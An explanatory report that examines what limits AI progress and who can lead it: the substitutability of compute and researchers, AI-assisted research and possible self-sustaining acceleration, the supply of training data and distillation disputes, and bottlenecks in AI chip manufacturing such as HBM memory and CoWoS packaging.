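F is effective research effort, K is compute for research, L is research labor, and γ (gamma) is the weight on compute. The elasticity σ (sigma) measures how easily one input replaces the other. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. At σ = 0, progress depends entirely on the scarcer input, as in the min function Dafoe used.

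Suppose a developer gets ten times as much research labor but no more compute, and the two have equal weights. At σ = 0.5, effort rises to

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8 times its old level.

Research effort rises to 3.2 times its original level at σ = 1 and 4.3 times at σ = 2. With a hundred times the labor, it rises to 2.0 times at σ = 0.5, 10 times at σ = 1 and 30 times at σ = 2. The shortage of compute prevents research effort from more than doubling at σ = 0.5, however much labor is added, but there is no such limit at σ = 1 or above.

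In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that time. If companies raised compute per employee proportionally more than the relative price changed, that suggests compute was a good substitute for people. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58.

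Another version of the estimate assumed that research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, instead of on raw compute. The price of a FLOP fell, but frontier models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive. This version gave an elasticity of substitution of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make compute and labor perfect complements.

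Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also less stable than they suggest. It falls to 1.49 when they drop the years before 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently. They call the results qualitatively similar, but an estimate of 0.89 implies that compute and researchers are complements rather than substitutes.

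People who train large models give some support to the second version. Anson Ho reports that Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that looked good at small scale and failed at large scale. Even a clever researcher needs a lot of chips to identify those ideas. Cunningham and colleagues propose a better test, in which a developer would give teams random amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest simply asking managers what they could do with twice the researchers or twice the compute.

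### How much compute goes to experiments

Spending records show that developers rely heavily on experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. The inference figure probably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Even so, this split looks very different from the older estimates that had inference using most of the compute.

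OpenAI spent only about $500 million of the $5 billion on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The total comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year was over. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs, and its estimate for GPT-4.5 is based on guesses about the number of chips and the length of the run.

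Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

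These are shares of spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so their share of the actual arithmetic is probably lower.

If most of the cost of a model is finding out what works, a follower that already knows the answer could build a similar one for much less. It should use a larger share of its research compute for final training runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share is also uncertain, because it falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded from the final runs. Both companies used most of their research compute for other work, so they still had to experiment despite imitating others.

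### AI systems as researchers

AI systems now do some of this research, and developers report large effects, several of which Cunningham and colleagues collected. Anthropic staff surveyed for the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

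None of these figures measures how much faster research progresses. Lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. OpenAI's 100-fold increase is less impressive than it sounds because the share must have started at 1% or less. It is still good evidence that OpenAI's researchers find AI coding useful, since they could have used those chips for experiments.

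METR has also tested AI research more directly, by setting AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Each 1% improvement by human contributors cost about $2,500 in labor. The agents' first improvements cost less, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. These results come from a single run of the agents, so another might have gone further. They fit other results that Cunningham and colleagues report, in which AI systems generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimization problem but often fail at complex debugging.

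### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI research could keep accelerating without any growth in human researchers or chips. They follow an improvement around a loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if

return to research × effect of capability on effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1.

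They set the return to research at 1, because both efficiency and research effort had been growing about threefold a year. They use 6.5 for the last term, which means doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. The product exceeds 1 if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. If Claude's effect on productivity grew from nothing to a fourfold gain over those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%. The product is then about 0.56, so each improvement leads to further improvements a little over half as large, and the acceleration dies out.

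This conclusion depends heavily on the first term. If efficiency is growing tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort only threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% per point. Anthropic's reported gain would then be enough, but a twofold gain, in line with the top of METR's survey, would still fall short at 4.4% per point. Developers now use so much AI that research effort may be growing more than threefold a year, which would lower the return.

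Other estimates fall between these cases. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites returns of 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research, and concludes that productivity gains haven't reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. Anson Ho thinks such estimates wrongly attribute gains from larger training runs to researchers. If he is right, automating research would achieve less than these estimates imply.

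Tasks that only people can do might also slow the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that complement one another. Efficiency gains let a developer run more AI labor on the tasks it has already automated, while capability gains reduce the share that still needs people. If that share stays fixed, extra AI labor adds less and less. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it can't show whether chips would limit research once people no longer did.

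### From a lead in compute to a lead in research labor

Automated research could change who leads even if it never causes runaway acceleration. Developers have always used chips to run experiments, but now they can also use them to run AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu model a developer's research labor as its human staff plus the number of AI researchers its chips can run.

Suppose two developers each employ 2,000 researchers, and one has ten times as many chips. Without AI researchers, the larger developer's research effort is 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3 times the smaller one's when σ is 0.5, 1 or 2. If the smaller developer can also run 2,000 AI systems, each as good as a human researcher, and the larger one can run 20,000, they have 4,000 and 22,000 researchers in total. The larger developer's effort is then between seven and eight times the smaller one's at all three values of σ, because it is ahead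 in both labor and compute. Uncertainty about σ therefore greatly affects estimates of how much AI speeds up research, but has much less effect on which developer benefits most.

Crowding would shrink this advantage. At λ = 0.5, seven to eight times the effort produces new ideas less than three times as fast. The larger developer would also need some of its chips to serve customers, and the smaller one could copy its discoveries. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how far copying could go. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But larger developers can copy smaller ones too, and a follower that learns a method on the day of release might still need three months to train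 its own model.

Distillation helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI guesses that it could make up for a several-fold gap in compute, but probably not a tenfold one. Followers can distill only the models they can access. A leader could keep its best model private, which would stop rivals from distilling it or using it for their own AI research. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the gains from AI-assisted research were perhaps noticeable but not decisive. It expected that to change within a few years, and the gap in capabilities could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

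## Audits of training data

Until recently, data, unlike researchers and chips, gave no developer much advantage over the others. Language models learned mostly from text on the public web, which anyone could collect with a crawler (a program that visits and saves web pages) or download from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion pages. Data affects who can compete only if some developers can get data that others can't. That could happen if the free text runs out, its owners restrict access to it, or the most useful data no longer comes from the web.

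### How much text there is

The standard estimate comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, which they updated in 2024. They count text in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. One token is about 0.8 English words. For the part of the web that search engines cover, they calculate

tokens = web pages × bytes per page × tokens per byte.

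They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, the average page at 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token at four bytes. These figures imply about 440 trillion tokens. All three inputs are uncertain, so they ran simulations over plausible values and got a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of the spread comes from the number of pages, which could be between 100 billion and 1,200 billion.

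Much of this text is junk. Filtering experiments suggest that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. They can also train on the good text several times, which Villalobos and colleagues treat as worth three to five times as much text. Taking 20% and a factor of four gives

510 trillion × 0.2 × 4 ≈ 400 trillion tokens,

which is about the effective stock they arrive at.

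The largest known training sets in 2024 held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had historically grown 2.4x a year. At that rate, a set of 15 trillion tokens would grow to match the stock of 400 trillion in a little under four years. The full projection, which also allows for limits on compute, estimates that models will use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. Developers who train on extra text to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run would use it up about a year sooner.

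The shortage would reach the leaders first. Villalobos and colleagues assume that a well-balanced training run uses

D = √((20/6) × C)

tokens, where C is its compute in FLOP. A run that needs 400 trillion tokens therefore takes about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, and few developers will be able to afford one. A developer with a hundredth of that compute needs only a tenth of the text. Running out of public text would on its own help followers catch up, unless the leaders find something else to train on.

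Private text is one possible source of more training data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens, and that messaging apps hold about as many. Using all of this text would postpone the shortage by only about a year and a half. No single developer could get all of it, because rival companies own it, and training on private messages would seriously breach privacy.

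### Text written by AI systems

Developers can also generate text with the models they already have. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that such synthetic data can fully replace human text in pre-training. Mixing the two can make training five to ten times faster, but the resulting model is no better than one trained on human text. Models trained entirely on synthetic data do well when they are small or built for narrow tasks. The evidence for synthetic data is more favorable in post-training, where it has improved reasoning and the handling of long documents.

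Stanford HAI also argues that careful data selection can make up for size. Its example is Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer weights than Grok 4. It says the two models achieve comparable results on several benchmarks, but this overstates Olmo's performance on the one benchmark it charts, a mathematics competition on which Olmo scores 78% and Grok 4 about 93%. That is still very good for such a small model, and it suggests that a modest developer with good data can get fairly close.

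Developers who crawl the web now also collect text generated by other companies' models, even if they don't intend to. According to an analysis by the firm Graphite, cited by Stanford HAI, AI systems have generated more than half of newly published online content since January 2025.

### Websites that turn crawlers away

Site owners can use robots.txt, a small file of instructions on their server, to ask crawlers to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, but the major search engines comply. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) measured how many sites were using the file to ask this of AI developers. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits training data, produced the study.

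The audit covered the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text to each of three public collections of web text, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, or about 3,950 sites after removing overlaps. It also covered 10,000 sites drawn at random from the ten million that appear in all three collections. For each site, the researchers looked up copies of robots.txt and the terms of service in the Wayback Machine, a web archive, for each month from January 2016 to April 2024.

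Restrictions jumped in mid-2023, right after OpenAI and Google introduced separate names for AI crawling, which sites could use to block it. Within a year, the share of text in the three collections that came from sites completely barring at least one AI organization rose from about 1% to 5–7%. For the large sites, it rose from under 3% to 20–33%, and for large news sites, from 3% to nearly 45%. Longpre and colleagues forecast that a further 7 to 11 percentage points of the large sites' text would be off limits by April 2025.

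The restrictions varied by developer. The large sites in C4 barred OpenAI's crawler from 25.9% of their text, Anthropic's from 13.3% and Meta's from 4.1%. OpenAI, the most famous developer, faced the most restrictions, and a newcomer with an unknown crawler would have faced very few. Sites barred Google's AI crawler from 9.8% of the text but its search crawler from only 1.0%, presumably because they wanted to stay in search results, so Google was in a better position than the first figure suggests.

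The study measures what site owners wanted, which may differ a lot from what data developers have. A new company can still download old copies of web text such as C4, which dates from April 2019, before nearly all of these restrictions, but it can't get recent news and discussion that way. Terms of service are stricter than robots.txt and restrict about half of the text in the three collections, but most crawlers ignore them, so they matter mainly if someone goes to court.

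### What access costs

The largest bill so far for which the arithmetic is public went to Anthropic. Thousands of authors alleged that it had downloaded books in bulk from shadow libraries, which distribute pirated copies, and Anthropic settled in September 2025. Fortune (2026) gives the total as $1.5 billion for roughly 500,000 works:

$1.5 billion ÷ 500,000 = $3,000 per work.

The settlement is a poor guide to the market price of a book as training data, because the dispute was about how Anthropic had obtained the copies. Buying every title at an assumed $30 would have cost $15 million, plus scanning. The settlement is a better guide to legal risk. It equals 30% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 and is more than ten times the figure that Denain and Wu give for MiniMax. A small company might not have survived the same claim, though a company that American courts can't easily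 reach would worry less about one.

Some developers pay for training data in advance. Amazon signed a licensing agreement with the New York Times in May 2025 that lets it train on the newspaper's content, and Stanford HAI notes that Meta was reportedly in similar talks with news organizations by mid-2025. These deals cover the kind of text that sites had restricted most. A license shuts rivals out only if it is exclusive. Otherwise it is a fixed cost, which a company with hundreds of millions of users can bear more easily than one with a few thousand.

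### Expert examples, training environments and user records

Web text also doesn't fully match what developers now want to teach models. Longpre and colleagues found that much of it has little to do with the tasks people bring to chatbots. For instance, the web has plenty of finished computer programs but few records of how programmers debugged them. Developers can pay specialists to write such examples, or they can use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces whatever worked. This requires RL environments, which consist of a task, somewhere to carry it out (such as a copy of a software project) and an automatic check of the result.

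Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American developers now use more than half of their compute for RL-related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A web page is ready to use once downloaded, but a model learns from an RL environment only by making thousands of attempts in it, which takes compute. If two companies bought the same environment, the one with more compute would get more training from it.

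Paying people to write is too expensive to replace the web as a source of training text. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Some developers can afford small amounts of expert work. A thousand specialists paid $100 an hour for 2,000 hours would cost $200 million, which is 4% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024 but more than all of MiniMax's.

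The suppliers don't look like a chokepoint. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* describes data production as a low-margin business that is easy to enter, and predicts that Chinese suppliers will serve Chinese developers as American ones serve American developers. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list purchased RL environments, along with smuggled chips, among the things Chinese developers get from the United States.

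Records of product use are harder to buy. A company with many users can see what people ask for, where they correct the model and when they give up, and it can train on these records if its terms and the law permit. Interconnected considers Xiaomi's data from its devices and ByteDance's from its video apps at least as good as Apple's or Google's. This is one writer's judgment, and data on video habits may do little to teach a model to write software. If the judgment is roughly right, user data gives large consumer companies in both countries an advantage over independent developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek.

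### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

A follower can avoid much of this expense through distillation, which means training its own model on answers from a leader's model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that these answers are a kind of synthetic data generated by someone else's model. Fairly small amounts can help. Hindustan Times describes an experiment in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

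In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in a letter that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic calls distillation legitimate in itself and distills its own models, but it objects to competitors distilling them in breach of its terms and its ban on use from China. It made further accusations in June (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*, 2026) and September (Exame, *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização*, 2026).

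| Anthropic's accusation | Companies | Period of activity | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | – | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | April to June | 28.8 million | 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12 million | – |

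The two Alibaba counts overlap in time, so they can't simply be added together. The first works out to about 1,150 exchanges per account and the second to 43,000. Anthropic may have been describing separate campaigns or may have changed how it counts.

NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* describes another claim from the September report. Anthropic says that in one instance Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's replies as Kimi's, and probably trained on them afterwards. If so, Moonshot's training data may have included real customers' requests paired with Claude's replies.

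Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek didn't respond. China's Commerce Ministry responded after American security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, report that the ministry called the charges groundless, said developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones, and accused Washington of applying a double standard. Computer Weekly reports that the American companies have themselves been widely accused of training on other people's work without permission. Those accusations make it harder for American developers to argue that taking data without consent is always theft, though they don't settle whether Chinese companies used fake accounts.

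Outsiders can't check the numbers in the table, because Anthropic holds the logs and decides which accounts belong to whom. It also has a commercial interest in the matter. The best independent evidence is *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters review in The Straits Times of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The documents describe researchers using American models to produce answers and code, companies building software to automate the process, and specialist workers preparing the results for training smaller Chinese models. They establish that the practice is common in Chinese industry, but they don't confirm any particular count or that fake accounts were involved.

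Tests on the models themselves are weaker evidence. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. A model could pick up these traits from the AI-written text now common on the web, or from another model that already had them. Lambert observes in *How distillation is used today* that open-weight models have become good enough to serve as teachers, which makes it hard to trace the origin of a model's training data.

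### Whether data keeps anyone out

People who study Chinese AI disagree about how much distillation contributes. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in Hindustan Times, estimates that without it China's lag behind the best American models could almost double. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be (2026)* argues that its effect has been oversold, because answers from a frontier model give a follower's model a good start on reasoning, but Chinese developers wouldn't slow down much if they lost access. Interconnected expects a temporary setback that would hurt independent developers most. These are all informed guesses, since no one has trained the same model with and without a rival's answers at full scale. But even Khan's estimate implies a delay of some months rather than exclusion.

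Distilled data is also cheap. If the 151 million exchanges in Anthropic's largest accusation averaged 2,000 tokens of output, they would total about 300 billion tokens. At $50 per million tokens, the price Exame gives for Anthropic's Fable model, that is about $15 million, or 1% of the authors' settlement. Anthropic says new defenses have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though perhaps not permanently. Cuts of that size would have left the same campaign with between 1.5 million and 15 million exchanges, still more than the 800,000 examples in DeepSeek's experiment. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that buying conversations from third parties is harder to stop than collecting them directly.

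The argument that data concentrates power is stronger at the frontier. A leader can't get further ahead by distillation, so it has to create new data through RL, expert work and its own users, and RL takes a great deal of compute. Data there mostly adds to the advantage of whoever already has chips and money. Followers then get part of the benefit for much less, as long as the leader keeps selling access. This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer think the present lag is a bad guide to what would happen if American developers deliberately slowed down. Chinese progress that depends on American models would slow too, but progress based on China's own chips, researchers and data would continue.

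Because data is easy to copy, a government can more practically control access to the models that generate it than the data itself. Restricting access costs money, however. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic might give up about 5% to 7% of its revenue because of its new defenses.

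## Studies of how AI chips are made

Making an advanced AI chip takes machines, materials and skills from companies in several countries, and at some stages only one company can do the work. Chipmakers keep most of their output figures secret, so researchers estimate production from company accounts, analysts' surveys and the dimensions of the chips.

The table lists the main suppliers at each stage. Most of the shares come from Epoch AI and from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, which are stages with so few suppliers that whoever controls them can cut others off.

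| Stage | Main suppliers | Share of the market | Main locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | 86% of AI chips | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | 74% | United States |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | 100% | Netherlands, with optics from Germany |
| Advanced wafer fabrication | TSMC | About 90% | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | 57%, 22%, 21% | South Korea; Micron is American |
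| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC | About 90% | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Hon Hai, Wistron and others | – | Taiwanese companies with plants in several countries |

### From design to server

Nvidia's B200 passes through all of these stages. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the chip's production cost at about $6,400 and its gross margin at about 80%, which implies a price of around $32,000. Memory accounts for $2,900 of the cost and packaging for $1,100. The processor accounts for less than 15% of the cost.

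Nvidia's engineers first describe what the circuits should do. Design software then turns the description into a layout of about 200 billion transistors and checks it for errors, because a mistake found after manufacturing can delay the chip by months. A new entrant needs several years to develop a competitive chip, and then has to persuade programmers to rewrite software that they built for Nvidia's. Google and Amazon have managed it, partly because they use the chips themselves. Stanford HAI estimates that Nvidia has just over 60% of the world's AI compute. Nvidia's share of AI chips is higher, at 86%, probably because that figure leaves out many chips that companies design for themselves.

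A foundry then prints the design onto wafers, discs of silicon 300 millimeters across. It coats a wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto it, etches the pattern into the surface, and repeats this for dozens of layers. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. ASML's machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, which makes them emit EUV light. Glass and air absorb this light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, which are exceptionally smooth.

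ASML worked on EUV for about two decades before chipmakers used it in mass production. A rival would have to develop the light source and find another company able to make the mirrors. Chipmakers can print some of the same patterns with older machines by exposing each layer several times, but the consultancy Deloitte says this is much slower and more expensive. The supply of other equipment and materials is less concentrated. Five companies have 70% of the market for chipmaking equipment as a whole, and Japan is a leading source of wafers and chemicals.

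TSMC makes the B200's processor as two pieces of silicon, called dies, of about 800 square millimeters each. Many dies are defective. Epoch AI assumes that 40% to 70% work, with 60% most likely. About 62 dies of this size fit on a wafer, so a foundry gets about 25 working dies per wafer if 40% work and 43 if 70% do. The wafer costs about $17,000 in either case. A new foundry would probably start near 40% or lower. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that an advanced factory costs tens of billions of dollars and also depends on know-how that is hard to replicate. TSMC can pay for such factories from existing sales, since advanced processes (7 nanometers and below) brought in 74% of its wafer revenue in 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026).

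The processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can supply it. HBM solves this by stacking several layers of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers, and placing the stacks right beside the processor. The memory maker has to connect the layers with thousands of tiny vertical wires, and Nvidia tests each supplier's product before buying it. Experience with ordinary memory helps but isn't enough. Samsung, the largest DRAM maker, still fell behind SK hynix in HBM. The shares in the table can change quickly. Micron's was in the mid-teens by June 2026, according to *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중”* (Kim, 2026).

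In CoWoS packaging, TSMC joins the dies and memory stacks on an interposer, a thin layer of very fine wiring, and mounts the result on a base. If the package fails its final test, everything in it is lost, including $2,900 of memory, so switching to an inexperienced packager is risky. TSMC's share may be somewhat lower than 90%. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, forecast that by the end of 2025 TSMC would be able to package 65,000 wafers a month, and ASE and Amkor 17,000 between them, which would give TSMC 79% of the three companies' combined capacity.

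Finally, contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron mount the chips in servers with networking and cooling equipment. This is the easiest stage to enter. It takes money and good logistics, but several companies do it and customers can switch between them.

### Which component limits production

A stage of chip production controlled by one or a few companies doesn't necessarily limit output, because those companies may have spare capacity. Epoch AI therefore looked for the limit by comparing supply and demand in 2025 for three components: advanced logic dies (the processors), high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging. It found that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's CoWoS and HBM supply but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. It concluded that packaging and memory were the main bottlenecks.

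Because factories make a chip's components well before the finished chip is sold, Epoch AI assumed that the logic dies were made about 16 weeks before shipment and packaged about 8 weeks before. Chips shipped in 2025 would therefore contain dies made roughly from September 2024 to August 2025, so Epoch AI compared demand with a third of the 2024 wafer supply plus two-thirds of the 2025 supply.

Epoch AI estimated the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's revenue from each process by the estimated price of a wafer. For example, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3-nanometer wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At an estimated $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, and since TSMC has about 90% of the market, the world total was about 445,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC made 385,000. Epoch AI based its packaging figures on analysts' estimates of TSMC's capacity, and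 its HBM figures on the dollar value of sales.

To work out the demand for components, Epoch AI estimated how many chips each designer had sold, added those in stock or in production, and multiplied the total by the components each chip needs. It included chips that export rules had stopped Nvidia from selling, 600,000 to 700,000 of one model alone, because these had used up components too.

Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation. Epoch AI gave each uncertain input, such as a wafer price or a manufacturing delay, a low, a likely and a high value. The simulation then picked a value for each input at random, calculated the shares, and repeated the process. Epoch AI reports 10,000 repetitions for the current version, and gives the median result and the range that contains 90% of the results.

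That version counts logic wafers when they are finished, about 10 weeks before shipment instead of 16. The four designers' shares are then about 90% for HBM, 87% for CoWoS and 10% for logic, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the timing. The quarterly figures show the bottleneck moving from CoWoS to HBM. The designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in late 2024 and 99% in early 2025, but only 83% to 86% after TSMC expanded it. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025, partly because newer chips carry more memory.

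AI chips use a low share of logic production, so AI companies could take much more of it from other users. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably uses more 3-nanometer wafers than all four AI chip designers combined. If Nvidia needs more wafers, it can outbid a phone maker for them, but there is no comparable group of customers to outbid for HBM.

The HBM share alone is weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks. AI chips are the main use for HBM, so their designers would buy most of it even in a glut, and a supply figure based on sales leaves out anything the memory makers could have produced but didn't sell. The better evidence is that SK hynix and Micron had sold out for the year. Epoch AI's packaging figure is based on capacity, so it can show whether some went unused. The fall to about 84% suggests some did in late 2025, unless designers outside the study were using it.

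### From packaging wafers to finished chips

Epoch AI's parameters make it possible to work out how many chips a given packaging capacity yields. A wafer of the packaging process that the B200 uses costs about $17,000, and packaging adds about $1,100 to each finished chip, so one wafer yields about 15 chips:

$17,000 ÷ $1,100 ≈ 15.

This is only approximate because Epoch AI estimated the two prices in different ways. At that rate, 10,000 packaging wafers a month produce 150,000 B200s. Each B200 needs two dies, so a logic wafer with 62 dies holds enough for 31 chips. If 60% of the dies work and 90% of the packages pass their tests, the number of logic wafers needed is

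150,000 ÷ (31 × 0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 9,000.

Each chip also carries 192 gigabytes of HBM at about $15 a gigabyte, so with the same packaging losses the memory costs

150,000 × 192 × $15 ÷ 0.9 = $480 million.

The next table compares these amounts with the monthly world supply in late 2025.

| Component | Needed for 150,000 B200s | Monthly supply, late 2025 | Share of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 10,000 wafers | About 70,000 wafers | 14% |
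| Advanced logic | 9,000 wafers | About 360,000 wafers | 2.5% |
| HBM | $480 million | $3.7 billion | 13% |

If Nvidia had used all 70,000 packaging wafers for B200s, it would have made about a million chips a month. That would have taken about 90% of the HBM and only 17% of the logic wafers. If just 40% of the dies had worked, the logic share would have risen only to 26%, so a large error in the die yield wouldn't change which components run short first.

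Other errors could matter more. Designers report revenue by division, not by chip, so Epoch AI has to guess the mix of models. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, and Epoch AI draws a straight line between analysts' estimates for the end of each year. Its estimate of packaging supply also excludes ASE and Amkor. If DIGITIMES' forecast for them was right, the four designers' share of packaging worldwide could be noticeably below 87%.

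Epoch AI compared its results with other analysts' and found good agreement. For instance, TrendForce puts Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, and Epoch AI puts it at 69%. But Epoch AI took its packaging capacities partly from SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry website, and then used SemiWiki's estimates of designers' packaging shares as a check, so that part of the agreement is weaker evidence. The study also doesn't track Huawei, Microsoft, Meta and several smaller designers, so it measures how much the largest American designers use rather than the whole AI industry's use.

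### The memory shortage of 2026

In 2026 the shortage spread from HBM to ordinary memory. Factories make both from DRAM wafers, but *Single 32-bit Sub-Channel DDR5 DIMMs* (2026) reports that HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit. Each wafer that a manufacturer switches from ordinary memory to HBM therefore yields only about a third as many bits. The paper cites a projection that AI would use about 20% of the world's DRAM wafers in 2026.

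Ordinary DRAM became much more expensive in the second quarter of 2026, while HBM was cheaper than a year before, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). The current generation of HBM was losing value and its successor, HBM4, was late. The DRAM revenue share of SK hynix, which depends most on HBM, fell from 39% to 26% in a year. It recovered to 29% in the third quarter, when Samsung had 38%, Micron 21% and China's CXMT 9%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). These shares cover all DRAM, so they don't show who leads in HBM, but they suggest that memory makers had less reason than before to convert more production to HBM, since ordinary memory had become so profitable.

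Forecasts of when the shortage will end keep getting later. In October 2025 SK hynix expected HBM supply to remain tight through 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). By August 2026 its chief executive expected the memory shortage to last until the end of 2030, according to Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs through the end of 2030* (2026). Memory makers benefit when customers expect a long shortage, because those customers sign contracts earlier and on better terms for the seller. Some new supply is coming, though. Micron plans to ship from a new factory in Taiwan by mid-2027 and to expand its HBM production with a packaging plant in Singapore in the first half of that year.

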